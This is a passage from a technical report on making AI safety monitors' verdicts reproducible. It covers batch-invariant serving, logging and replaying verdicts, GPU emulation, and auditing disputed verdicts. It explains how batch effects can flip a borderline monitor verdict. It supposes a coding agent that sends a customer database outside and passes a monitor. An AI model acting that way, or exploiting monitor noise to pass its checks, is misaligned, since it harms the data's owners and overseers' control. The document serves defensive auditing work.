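*Vosti* traces part of the problem to layers in Gemma that attend only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it needs to apply the window. That choice also affects how the kernel divides its work, so a longer text in the same batch can change the bits computed for a short one. In SGLang's Triton kernels, prefill and decode use different algorithms.

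Vosti is also the name of an inference engine that the researchers built to meet the definition. It selects its kernels at startup and never changes them in response to load. It reuses a cached passage only after checking that the tokens match exactly. The researchers then wrote a computer-checked proof that load and caching cannot change a request's logits.

The proof has two layers. The engine layer covers scheduling and the cache, and assumes that each kernel's result depends only on its input. It shows by induction that every value in the cache equals the value a fresh calculation would give. This is true at the start because the cache is empty. If it is true before a step, the step reads correct values, so its logits and the new values it stores also equal those of a fresh calculation.

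The kernel layer justifies treating kernels as functions in this way. For matrix multiplication, a solver compares a row processed in a batch of any size with the same row processed alone. Both calculations start from zero and perform the same operations on the same blocks of numbers in the same order, so they produce the same bits. For attention, the solver must also show that extra blocks of masked tokens don't change the running result.

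The researchers did not prove everything the guarantee depends on. They trust the compiler, the chip and the link between the two layers, and assume that certain values in the attention calculation are finite, which the engine does not check while running. The current version runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models. The proof is about 65,000 lines long and covers 14,000 lines of engine code.

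Vosti's outputs matched in all 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, 5,488 in total. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, it processed prompts more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang, because its kernels work in small blocks that suit generating tokens better than processing prompts.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* measured this with the 11 requests mentioned earlier. When one needed determinism, SGLang had to run the whole batch in its deterministic mode, and throughput fell by 56%, from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

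The method that *LLM-42* proposes reached 911 tokens per second in the same situation. It uses the ordinary kernels and checks their output:

1. The server reads the prompt without mixing it with other prompts. This makes the first output token repeatable.
2. It writes the next tokens in the usual way, in a batch with other requests.
3. After a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, it passes them through the model again in a computation that always has the same shape. This gives the token that the model would choose at each position.
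4. If the tokens agree, the server releases them to the user. If not, it keeps those before the first disagreement, replaces the next one with the token from the check, and discards the rest.

The server also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, so small differences do not carry over into later tokens. The method guarantees identical text as long as the kernels behave consistently for a given shape. The logits from the fast pass can still vary, so a monitor that compares a score with a threshold should take the score from step 1 or from the check.

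The advantage shrinks when every request needs determinism, as it would on a server that only runs monitors. In its own tests, *LLM-42* was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. But *CoRun* reports that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when all requests needed checking. The check rejected 18% of the tokens from Qwen3-8B and 45% of those from a mixture-of-experts model. The two studies used different models and baselines, so an operator can't assume that either result will apply to a particular judge.

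LLM-42 also cannot share a prefix cache between requests, because its prefill and its checks add numbers in different orders. A judge with a long policy would have to process the policy again for every verdict.

### Padding every batch to the same size

*CoRun* prevents the variation instead of correcting it. Its starting point is that most ordinary kernels satisfy a weaker condition than batch invariance. Let F be a kernel, let X be a batch of n requests with a particular text in row i, and let X′ be a batch of m requests with the same text in row j. A batch-invariant kernel satisfies

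F(X)ᵢ = F(X′)ⱼ for any batch sizes n and m

A position-invariant kernel only has to satisfy this condition when n = m. It may add numbers differently in a batch of 32 than in a batch of 256, but it must add them the same way for every row within a batch.

CoRun therefore keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone, then generates replies in batches of exactly 256 rows, filling any empty rows with padding. It doesn't split attention during decoding, because the way attention is split depends on the lengths of the other texts in the batch. Each request has its own random-number generator, so it gets the same random numbers wherever it is in the batch.

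The study proves by induction that a request's output cannot depend on the other requests in its batch. Processing the prompt on its own gives the same starting state each time. If the state is the same before a step, the fixed batch size gives the same logits, and the request's own random numbers select the same token. The proof is a pen-and-paper argument and does not include a computer-checked analysis of the kernels, as Vosti does. The matching outputs reported earlier support it only for short outputs, because the test generated at most eight tokens per prompt.

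The proof also assumes that the kernels are position-invariant. Kasa and colleagues found an exception on their GPU, where moving a text to another row of a batch with the same shape changed its logits by about 0.00001, though no label changed. The checks in LLM-42 depend on the same property, so an operator who uses either method should test it by moving a request through every row of the batch.

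CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, depending on the model and workload. It works best on a busy server, where real requests fill most of the 256 rows. With only one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode whenever the fixed size exceeded 64. It would therefore suit a judge that runs overnight on saved transcripts better than one that handles occasional requests.

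### Recomputing only the close calls

MarginGate, a method by Chu and colleagues, runs a repeatable computation only when the gap between the two highest logits is below a threshold. If this computation produces a different token, the server uses that token and replaces the stored results for its position. All other tokens and stored results come from the ordinary kernels.

With Llama 3.1 8B, MarginGate recomputed 18.56% of the steps, and all the test outputs matched the reference. It took 29.0% longer than ordinary bf16, while LLM-42, which checked every token, took 64.6% longer. At a batch size of 64, the relative gap was smaller: MarginGate took 73.6% longer than bf16 and LLM-42 took 106.5% longer.

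The saving disappears if close calls are common. A reasoning model based on Qwen 7B needed a threshold so high that MarginGate recomputed about half of the steps. MarginGate took 84.5% longer than ordinary bf16, while LLM-42 took 72.0% longer. The MarginGate prototype has to restart part of the generation after each correction, so a version built into the engine might be faster.

MarginGate makes token changes rare but does not rule them out. The operator finds the threshold by testing, so a shift larger than any in the test could still change a token that the method doesn't recheck. The logits also still vary at every step it doesn't recheck. For a monitor with a one-token verdict, the method amounts to the review band described earlier, with a repeatable computation instead of a human reviewer.

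### What the methods cost

The measurements below come from different models, chips and baselines, so the rows are only comparable where these match.

| Method and source | Model and chip | Workload | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang deterministic mode, in *LLM-42* | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | 11 requests, one needing determinism | SGLang default | 56% lower throughput |
| LLM-42, in *LLM-42* | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | 11 requests, one needing determinism | SGLang default | 2% lower throughput |
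| SGLang deterministic mode, in *LLM-42* | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | 4,096 requests available at the start | SGLang default | 24% to 36% lower throughput |
| vLLM batch-invariant mode, in *CoRun* | Qwen3-235B-A22B, chip not named | 300 requests modelled on production traffic | vLLM default | 124 seconds instead of 37 |
| CoRun, in *CoRun* | Three large models, chip not named | Six workloads of 300 requests | vLLM batch-invariant mode | 15% to 324% higher throughput |
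| Vosti, in *Vosti* | Llama and Gemma models, H200 | Four simulated agent sessions | vLLM batch-invariant mode | Sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast |
| LLM-42, in Chu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, A6000 | Mathematics problems, batch of 8 | Ordinary bf16 | 64.6% longer |
| MarginGate, in Chu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, A6000 | Mathematics problems, batch of 8 | Ordinary bf16 | 29.0% longer |
| Batch-invariant matrix multiplication, in Kasa and colleagues | Small text classifiers, one GPU | Large batches | Standard kernels, same number format | 1.3 to 1.5 times the latency |

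The two rows with 11 requests use the model and chip from the study's main evaluation. The first of these rows shows one kind of worst case, in which all 11 requests slow down even though only one needs the guarantee. If every request needs the guarantee, the relevant comparison is the 24% to 36% loss in the row for 4,096 requests.

### Why these figures may mislead for monitors

Most of these benchmarks measure how fast a model writes. A guard model may read a transcript of 8,000 tokens and write a single word, so nearly all of its work is prefill. In the agent sessions that Vosti's developers simulated, decode took 91% to 93% of the time. Vosti's speed advantage over vLLM comes from decode, and its slower prefill would probably make it a poor choice for a monitor that writes only one word.

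*CoRun* reports that vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than three times as long as the default to finish the whole job, but only about twice as long to read the prompts (roughly 40 seconds against 20). Reading prompts one at a time was about as fast as the batch-invariant mode, at around eight prompts per second. This suggests that reading one at a time, the simplest method, can be competitive for guard models, although the comparison favours it because the other two servers were also writing replies.

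The time to the first token also matters, because a guard model's verdict is ready at that point. *LLM-42* measured it for chat requests arriving at 12 per second. The median was 27 milliseconds in SGLang's default mode, 53 in its deterministic mode and 45 with LLM-42 checking every request. The prompts were short, with a median of 136 tokens, and the same chip was generating long replies to other requests. A server that runs only a guard model would have no long replies to generate.

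When a guard model gives its verdict in the first token it generates, LLM-42 and CoRun both process each prompt alone. LLM-42 has nothing to check, and CoRun never reaches the stage where it pads the batch. An operator can get the same guarantee without either system by limiting an ordinary server to one request at a time.

The choice then depends largely on the length of the text and the policy. *CoRun* found that reading prompts separately slows serving less as they grow longer, because fewer long prompts can usefully share a batch. In Cankaya's tests, prompts above about 4,000 tokens gave the same bits in prefill at every batch size, so a monitor of long transcripts might need no special kernels. For short chat messages, batching and the prefix cache save far more compute. Rereading a 2,000-token policy for each 100-token message would be much slower than accepting a twofold slowdown from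 batch-invariant kernels, so a deterministic mode that keeps the cache is probably better.

A judge that generates hundreds of tokens of reasoning has a workload closer to those in the published benchmarks, though its input may still be much longer than its output. To compare the modes, the operator can replay a sample of recorded transcripts in each one, at normal and peak load, and measure verdicts per second and the time to each verdict. The sample needs the same mix of text lengths as real traffic, and the policy needs to be cached beforehand in modes that allow it.

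## Recording enough to replay a verdict later

Deterministic serving slows every call to the monitor so that a few disputed verdicts can be reproduced later. An operator can instead let the server run normally, record the conditions behind each verdict, and recreate them if someone disputes it. Recording adds very little overhead, but replaying a verdict is harder because it requires the same weights, the same software and a chip that rounds the same way.

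### What to record

Cankaya lists five things that determine the bits of a language model's output on ordinary inference engines, provided that no kernel uses atomic additions:

1. the chip model
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the server loads
3. the division of work between chips, for prefill and decode separately
4. the software versions and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every forward pass

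The first four may stay the same for weeks, so the operator can store them once and refer to them. The batch size can change with every token, because other requests join and leave while a judge is generating its reply. If the server runs prefill and decode separately, the log needs only one number per pass. If it mixes them, one pass may process 500 tokens of a new prompt while adding one token to each of 31 other replies. The log then needs the phase and length of every request in the pass, since these set the shapes of the matrices.

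The recorded software versions should include the GPU driver's. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that some GPU programs arrive without finished machine code. The driver translates them as they load, so a driver update can change the output bits even if the program doesn't change. Container images, a common way to archive a software stack, normally leave out the driver because it belongs to the host machine.

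Cankaya's list covers the arithmetic behind the logits. A monitor's verdict also depends on what happens before and after that arithmetic, so the operator should add:

- the exact bytes of the input text, and the token numbers that the model received
- the prompt template and policy text, including anything the template inserts, such as a date
- the sampler's settings, its seed and its position in the sequence of random numbers
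- the state of the prefix cache
- the parser, the threshold and anything else that affects the action, such as a count of recent denials

Replaying a verdict that used the prefix cache requires more than the number of reused tokens, because the cached values depend on the conditions under which the server first computed them, perhaps hours earlier for another user's request. That request may itself have reused older values. The server can avoid this chain by loading the policy alone at startup, as suggested earlier, if every request reuses that result and no other. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cached values for a 2,000-token policy take up about 260 megabytes, which is too much to save with each verdict but easy to save once.

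The record also needs the original output tokens, score and label to compare with the replay's. Cankaya suggests adding a cryptographic hash of some numbers from late in the computation, such as the last layer's values at the last token. Almost any earlier difference will change these numbers, so a short hash can stand in for gigabytes of intermediate results. A hash shows only whether two runs match, so it helps to store a few logits too, to measure how far apart the runs are.

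### The size of one record

Suppose a judge reads a 2,000-token policy and a 5,000-token transcript, then writes 300 tokens. If the server prefills the whole prompt in one pass, that pass produces the first output token and each of the other 299 takes one decode pass, for a total of 300 passes. Recording the batch size of each pass in four bytes adds 300 × 4 = 1,200 bytes to the log.

| Part of the record | Size |
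|---|---|
| Text of the transcript, at about four bytes per token | 20 kB |
| Token numbers of the policy and transcript, four bytes each | 28 kB |
| Output tokens | 1.2 kB |
| Batch size at each pass | 1.2 kB |
| Gap between the two leading logits at each step | 1.2 kB |
| Hashes of the weights, software image, template, policy, cache contents, parser and final logits | 0.2 kB |
| Sampler settings, threshold, score, label, action, chip and time | 0.2 kB |
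| Total | about 52 kB |

A server that mixes prefill and decode needs a longer log, which records the phase and length of each request in every pass. At four bytes per request per pass, 300 passes of 32 requests take 38.4 kilobytes. All 32 requests can share that log, so it still takes about 1.2 kilobytes per verdict.

At a million verdicts a day, the batch sizes would take up 1.2 gigabytes a day and the full records 52 gigabytes, before compression. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter judge in a 16-bit format take up 16 gigabytes, as much as the batch sizes for 13 million verdicts. The operator needs to store the weights only once per version, but has to keep every version, including fine-tuned ones that ran for only a few days, for as long as anyone might question its verdicts. Each software image can add several gigabytes.

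Chips are the hardest thing to preserve. The operator must either keep an old machine working or hope that a cloud provider still rents out the same chip.

### Running the replay

An ordinary inference engine forms its batches from whatever requests are waiting. To replay a verdict, the auditor needs a scheduler that instead forms batches from the log, adding filler requests until the number and lengths of requests in each batch match the recorded pass. The filler can be any text, unless the monitor calculates an 8-bit quantization scale over the whole batch.

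The auditor also feeds the model the recorded output tokens, even where the replay would have chosen different ones. If the replay produces a different 40th token, the remaining 260 steps can still be compared with the original run. Processing the whole output in a single prefill pass would be faster, but it may give different bits. The auditor therefore has to repeat the original passes one by one, starting from the first because each pass uses the stored results of the earlier ones.

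When a guard model gives its verdict in the first token it generates, the auditor reruns only the prefill. The log then has one entry, or a few if the server split the prompt into chunks.

Cankaya's experiments compared runs at chosen batch sizes, which is simpler than replaying the log of a busy server. An operator should therefore replay a random sample of recent verdicts and compare the hashes, which will reveal a missing log entry while the original machines are still running. By the 3/n rule given earlier, 300 matching replays in a row would put the failure rate below about 1%.

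### When the original chips are gone

A chip closely related to the original may give the same bits. Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B on seven NVIDIA products, ten times on each. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 all gave identical results, and two versions of the A100 matched each other. The A40 did not match the A100, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. An operator who retires H100s might therefore be able to replay verdicts on H200s, after checking that the monitor itself gives the same bits on both.

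A replay on a less closely related chip can still reveal large discrepancies. When Cankaya moved prefill runs between the A100 and H100, also using the wrong attention software made the difference 10.5 times as large as changing the chip alone, and using the wrong 4-bit compression method made it 26.7 times as large. But the effect of a wrong batch size did not stand out from that of the new chip.

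An auditor without the original hardware can get an exact match by imitating that hardware in software on an ordinary processor. This is difficult because NVIDIA does not publish exactly how its matrix circuits round. Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked it out in *Hawkeye* (March 2026) by feeding the circuits carefully chosen numbers. They found that Ampere chips add 16 products in two groups of eight, while Hopper chips such as the H100 add all 16 at once. Both align the numbers in each group to the largest one and cut off any bits below the last one they keep.

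Suppose the first eight products are 0.25 each, the ninth is 16,777,216 and the rest are zero. An Ampere chip adds the small products first and gets 2, which is large enough to survive the next addition. A Hopper chip lines up each 0.25 separately with the large number and cuts it off:

Ampere: (8 × 0.25) + 16,777,216 = 16,777,218

Hopper: 8 × 0 + 16,777,216 = 16,777,216

No kernel settings can make the Hopper circuit add in two groups within one instruction. Software on a processor can add either way, so it can imitate both chips. Badash and colleagues tested their imitation, Hawkeye, on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices and on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, and every result matched. The tests covered 16-bit and 8-bit formats and three generations of chips. Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues left attention and the assembly of a complete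 model to future work.

Cankaya's emulator, from June 2026, also imitates the other parts of a language model. NVIDIA chips calculate exponentials and square roots approximately, so Cankaya recorded the chip's results in tables. The table for one exponential instruction covers every possible 32-bit input and takes up 4 gigabytes. The emulator also has to add numbers in the same order as the original kernels, so Cankaya catalogued which kernel NVIDIA's closed matrix library selects for each matrix shape.

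All the emulator's tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. For the feed-forward part of a layer, every intermediate value from the emulator matched the chip's on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when both used the same open-source kernels. For the attention part, all 71 million values matched for a 4,000-token input on an A100. A complete pass through the model on an A100 also matched.

NVIDIA's own library produced one exception. For a 100-token input on an H100, the library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not model, and 37.9% of the values in one matrix multiplication differed. Cankaya saw this only with inputs of fewer than 250 tokens, a length typical of chat messages.

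The tests covered only reading an input. A judge also generates output, so replaying its verdict would also require emulated decode kernels. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, such as the gpt-oss models behind gpt-oss-safeguard. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no numerical operation that the emulator lacks.

Two estimates of emulation speed differ by a factor of hundreds. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter judge that handles 7,300 tokens needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Cankaya assumes, without measuring it, that a 192-core server processor could run about 16 trillion operations per second and that emulation would be at least ten times slower. At a tenth of the full speed, the replay would take just over a minute. Hawkeye's unoptimized baseline code took about 50 seconds to multiply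 two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, the same replay would take about 12 hours, which may still be acceptable for a single important verdict.

Software can become unavailable, just as chips can. In the study that warns about drivers, Yang and colleagues rebuilt the arithmetic of NVIDIA's closed matrix library as open-source kernels. These kernels matched the library bit for bit in every test on the H100, GB200 and GB300, except in cases affected by a bug in the library. A short description of how each kernel divides its sums is enough to rebuild the calculation, so an operator could store these descriptions in the record. The rebuilt kernels would still need a chip with the right circuits.

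### Monitors that can move between chips

Emulation is only necessary because ordinary kernels use arithmetic specific to one type of chip. An operator can avoid it by using kernels with portable arithmetic, but these have to be in place before the monitor gives its verdict, because they can't reproduce the rounding of ordinary kernels.

**Different numbers of chips.** Zhang and colleagues keep the order of addition the same however many chips share a layer. They always add partial sums in pairs, then add the pairs in pairs, and so on. With four partial sums, the order is

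(p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)

One chip can do all of this. With two chips, the first computes the left bracket and the second the right, and they combine the results in the same final addition. Together with batch-invariant kernels, this gave identical outputs for every combination of chip count and batch size in the tests. The tests compared configurations on one type of chip at a time, so they don't show that two types would give identical outputs.

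Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, avoids the matrix circuits. It converts 16-bit weights to 32 bits and multiplies them on the chip's general-purpose cores, which follow the public standard for floating-point arithmetic. The order of addition depends only on the shape of the matrices. Seven test multiplications each gave the same bits on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100.

ReproFuse does not control attention, so complete models matched less well across chips. The generated text was the same on all three chips in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and in the twelfth it differed on one problem. But when one of the chips was an H100, the gap between the two leading logits was bit-identical at only 9.6% of positions. A guard model's written verdict would therefore almost always be the same on a different chip, but its score usually would not match the stored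 one exactly.

**Different manufacturers.** *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips. Besides fixing the order of addition, RepOps always rounds twice when calculating a × b + c, because some chips round once and others twice. Apple's chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, because each manufacturer's generator gives different numbers.

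Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. It published checkpoints and hashes so that anyone can repeat a single training step on one consumer machine and check the result. RepOps slowed training by a factor of 5.2 to 6.8 with 8-bit arithmetic and 12.2 with 16-bit arithmetic on one server. A monitor runs only the forward pass, so its slowdown could be quite different.

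**Sums that need no rounding.** The order of addition stops mattering if the chip never has to round. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, exploit this with MXFP4, a format that stores numbers as 4-bit values and gives each block of 32 a shared scale. The values are multiples of one half, up to 6. Measured in halves, they are whole numbers up to 12, so the product of two of them is at most 144. If all the scales are equal, the sum of 4,096 products can't exceed

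144 × 4,096 = 589,824

FP32 stores every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so adding them in any order causes no rounding here. Unequal scales make the whole numbers larger, so the sum may exceed that limit. CertiSum checks for this while the model is running and uses an exact method to recompute any result it can't certify. For some operations, including attention, it uses the exact method from the start.

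Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got the same losses and final weights on both. They also tested inference, though only on AMD chips, by generating 64 tokens for each of 32 questions. Every token and log-probability was the same whether a question ran alone on one chip, in a batch of four, or in that batch on four chips.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) replaces every floating-point number in inference with integers and integer scales. Qwen2.5-0.5B then gave the same logits on an Apple processor and an AMD server processor. GLM-4.5-Air, with 107 billion parameters, produced the same seven-token answer on three networked machines as on a single host, with matching hashes after all 46 layers. The three-machine run took 634 seconds.

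Karim's method still requires a record of the batch, because the result can change with the batch, as with the shared 8-bit scales described earlier, or with the split between prefill and decode. Karim mentions another project, DetLLM, that does not have this problem. It gives identical logits for Qwen3-0.6B on two generations of NVIDIA chips and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors.

Converting a monitor to integers also changes its scores slightly. In one test, the integer version of Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same top token as the original at 509 of 512 positions. The operator should therefore set the thresholds after the conversion.

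| Method | Largest test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree of additions, Zhang and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter model on up to 8 chips | 22% to 63% longer than ordinary bf16, for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| ReproFuse, Cooper and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter model on three types of chip | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier 32-bit method |
| RepOps, Donaghy and colleagues | Training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 chips | 5.2 to 12.2 times slower than ordinary bf16 training |
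| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | Training an 8-billion-parameter model on two manufacturers' chips | 11.8% to 60.5% longer per training step than ordinary MXFP4 for large inputs, up to 77.3% for small ones |
| Integer inference, Karim | 107-billion-parameter model on three machines | No comparison with floating point |

None of these tests used a safety monitor. Karim's fastest run took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with a model of only half a billion parameters, which is too slow to check chat messages before a user sees them. An operator could still use slow, portable arithmetic for the small share of scores that fall in a review band, and ordinary kernels for the rest.

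### What defeats a replay

Some verdicts can't be replayed exactly even on the original chip. The server does not log the timing that decides the order of atomic additions, so the operator has to find the kernels that use these additions and replace them before deployment.

An auditor can sometimes recover missing cache information. If the log lists the earlier requests, the auditor can try to rebuild the cache by rerunning them in order. Otherwise, the auditor can only try likely cache states, such as an empty cache or one that holds just the policy, and check whether any of them reproduces the stored hash.

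If the monitor's weights are lost, its verdicts can never be replayed. A hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't restore a lost file. When another company hosts the monitor, the operator usually has no copy of the weights, so replay depends on what that company keeps.

Even with a complete record, a replay can also fail to match if the original computation was wrong. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without warning. A replay on a chip without the fault will not repeat the error, so the results will differ even though every recorded condition matches.

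There is little public evidence on how often silent data corruption affects monitors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about reliable data storage, cites an analysis by Meta that found silent corruption on about 1 in 1,000 of its machines. This figure is second-hand, and it counts affected machines rather than incorrect computations. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* adds that researchers still know little about the patterns of these errors in data-centre GPUs. Its own evidence comes from injecting faults into a detailed simulation of such a GPU.

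*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested how a single fault can affect a language model's answer. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter medical model 43 multiple-choice questions that it normally answered correctly and flipped one bit in a 32-bit sum during each run. Flips in the lowest 24 bits had no effect. Flips in the highest eight changed the generated text in 84.9% of runs but the chosen answer in only 5.8%.

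The model gave its answer near the start of its output, before the error had spread through many tokens. A guard model that puts its verdict first may be similarly resistant, but a judge that reasons for 300 tokens first may be more likely to change its verdict, because the error has more tokens to spread through.

When a replay does not match the record, the auditor should repeat it on several machines of the same type. If the replays agree with one another but not with the record, the cause could be a hardware fault, a condition missing from the log or tampering, and the auditor can't tell which from the replays alone. Recording each chip's serial number helps, because a cluster of mismatches on one machine suggests faulty hardware. For the most important verdicts, the operator can run the monitor on two chips of the same model, under the same conditions, before acting. Any mismatch then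 shows up while both machines are still available for testing.

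## Auditing an incident when the verdict may not repeat

Suppose a coding agent sends a customer database to an outside address, and the log shows that a safety monitor had marked the agent's transcript as safe. An investigator reruns the monitor on the same transcript and gets "unsafe". The investigator cannot tell from a single rerun whether the cause was tampering, a different model or a busier server, because the rerun raises four questions at once, and each needs different evidence.

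### Four questions

| Question | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the monitor decide? | The logged output, score, label and action | The software may have logged something the monitor never decided |
| Is the record authentic? | A tamper-evident log | The entry may have been wrong from the start |
| Did the stated model produce the verdict? | A replay, either exact or within a tolerance | Someone with the same model could have made a matching record later |
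| Would the monitor decide the same again? | Repeated runs under varied conditions | Conditions on the day may have been different |

A log can contain a verdict that the monitor never gave. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents handling invented compliance alerts and data errors. When the software found no decision in an agent's output, it filled in the last option on its list, and the log did not mark these cases. If a monitor's software did the same, a filled-in "safe" would look like a real one in the log. Some of the study's logs also listed the temperature as zero when the request had not set one.

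A tamper-evident log would not have caught either error, because nobody changed the entries afterwards. Such a log shows only whether a record has changed since the software wrote it. A common method is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

In a hash chain, changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system for checking regulatory documents that stores its verdicts in such a chain.

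Some logs contain hashes but no text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety-analysis tool that works this way by default, to limit the private data it stores. An investigator can check a transcript found elsewhere against the hash, but can't replay the incident if nobody kept the transcript.

Even a perfect replay doesn't prove that the monitor ran at the time recorded in the log. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about checks on a model's internal values. A match shows that the model computes those values from the text, but not that the model wrote the text. An operator that had skipped the monitor could run it after the incident and log the result with a false time, and the replay would still match. A hash of the log that an outsider received before the incident became known would expose the false entry.

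Finally, the investigator has to specify what must match between runs. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but repeated its sequence of tool calls for only 26%. In one case, the agent quarantined a faulty trade record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. If a monitor looks things up before it decides, the investigator also has to give it the saved results of those lookups, because a change in the database could change the verdict.

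### A score of 0.49 that comes back as 0.51

Suppose the monitor in the opening example is a two-class classifier with a threshold of 0.50. The logged score for "unsafe" was 0.49, and the rerun gives 0.51, so a change of only 0.02 reverses the label. If the two logits lie between 4 and 8, adjacent bf16 values are 0.03125 apart. The "unsafe" score is 0.492 when its logit trails by one such step and 0.508 when it leads by one. The pass and the block are therefore two rounding steps apart, which is well within the shifts that a change in batch size can cause.

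An auditor can use the same arithmetic to detect a false record. As shown earlier, logits between 16 and 32 can't produce a score between 0.469 and 0.500. A logged score of 0.49 would then mean that someone had edited the entry or that the monitor had run in a different number format. This check requires a log with several decimal places. If scores were rounded to two, 0.496 and 0.504 would both appear as 0.50, although only one passes.

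What the investigator may conclude from the 0.51 depends on how the operator served the monitor and what it recorded.

**If the serving was bit-reproducible**, rounding under load can't explain why the replay differs from the logged verdict. Either the text, policy, weights, software or chip has changed, a hardware fault corrupted one of the runs, or someone altered the log. The investigator should first compare the stored hashes, then replay other verdicts from the same machine and hour. If they all differ from their records, the configuration has probably changed since the incident. If 300 match and only the disputed one differs, the problem lies in that call or its record.

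Tampering is then a serious possibility, as is a temporary hardware fault. This argument works only if the guarantee held for this monitor on that day. Matching test replays from the same period would be good evidence that it did.

If the server ran normally and logged its conditions, the investigator can conclude little from the 0.51 score until they recreate those conditions. Suppose the transcript shared its batch with 11 other requests, and a replay in a batch of 12 with the recorded lengths gives 0.492 and reproduces the stored hash of the logits. This shows that the stated model, policy and text produce the logged score under the recorded conditions, and that the 0.51 came from running the transcript alone. The investigator can report that the transcript passed because of the batch it was in.

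The investigator can also estimate how likely the transcript was to pass by replaying it at every batch size the server used that day. If the sizes that give "safe" made up 70% of the monitor's calls, the transcript had about a 70% chance of passing. But if the recreated batch of 12 still gives 0.51, the possible causes are the same as with bit-reproducible serving, plus any condition missing from the log.

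**Only the label was kept.** The investigator has the label "safe" and a rerun that scored 0.51, but can't know that the original score was 0.49. Repeated runs can show whether "safe" was a plausible result. Suppose 60 of 200 independent runs, under loads like those on the day of the incident, return "safe". The estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 37%. An unedited log would then contain "safe" about 30% of the time, while a log that someone had edited to hide a block would always contain it. The label is only about three times as likely if someone edited the log, which is weak grounds for an accusation.

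If none of 300 runs returned "safe", that label would be at least 100 times as likely under tampering as under ordinary variation. But a different model or software version could explain it equally well, and an investigator who has only the label can't tell which of these caused it.

In all three situations, a person has to read the transcript to determine whether it was dangerous, because a score this close to the threshold means that the monitor could hardly separate the two classes.

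### Whether the pass caused the harm

A monitor's pass is rarely the only cause of an incident, because the agent first had to attempt something harmful. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for dividing responsibility among the steps of an agent's run. The tool restores the agent's state just before a step, has the same model take that step again, lets the run continue, and counts how often the harm recurs. Because the model may act differently on replay, the tool also records each original output, reports how often the replayed actions match, and gives a confidence interval for every effect.

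Redrawing one step at a time is misleading if the harm required two failures. If an agent attempts a theft and a monitor passes it, correcting either step would have prevented the theft, so each step looks fully responsible. Shah's tool therefore also calculates Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of the other steps, with some kept as they happened and others redrawn. In an artificial run where two steps had to fail together, the tool gave them 0.44 and 0.45. The correct values were equal shares of 0.91, or 0.455 each.

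Shah has checked the method only against artificial cases with known answers, and it does not cover real tools with side effects. For a monitor incident, an investigator could also force the verdict to "unsafe" and let the agent continue in a simulated environment. An agent that is denied may find another way to cause the same harm, in which case a correct verdict would have made little difference.

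### Checks that allow for rounding

An investigator may have the monitor's weights but not the original chip or a log of the batches. Karvonen and colleagues designed a test called Token-DiFR for this situation. It checks whether the recorded output differs from the output of a trusted copy of the model by more than honest runs usually do.

The provider keeps the prompt, the output tokens and the sampling seed. The verifier feeds the whole text through the trusted copy in one pass. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers that the original sampler used and calculates

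δ = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T × g[c])

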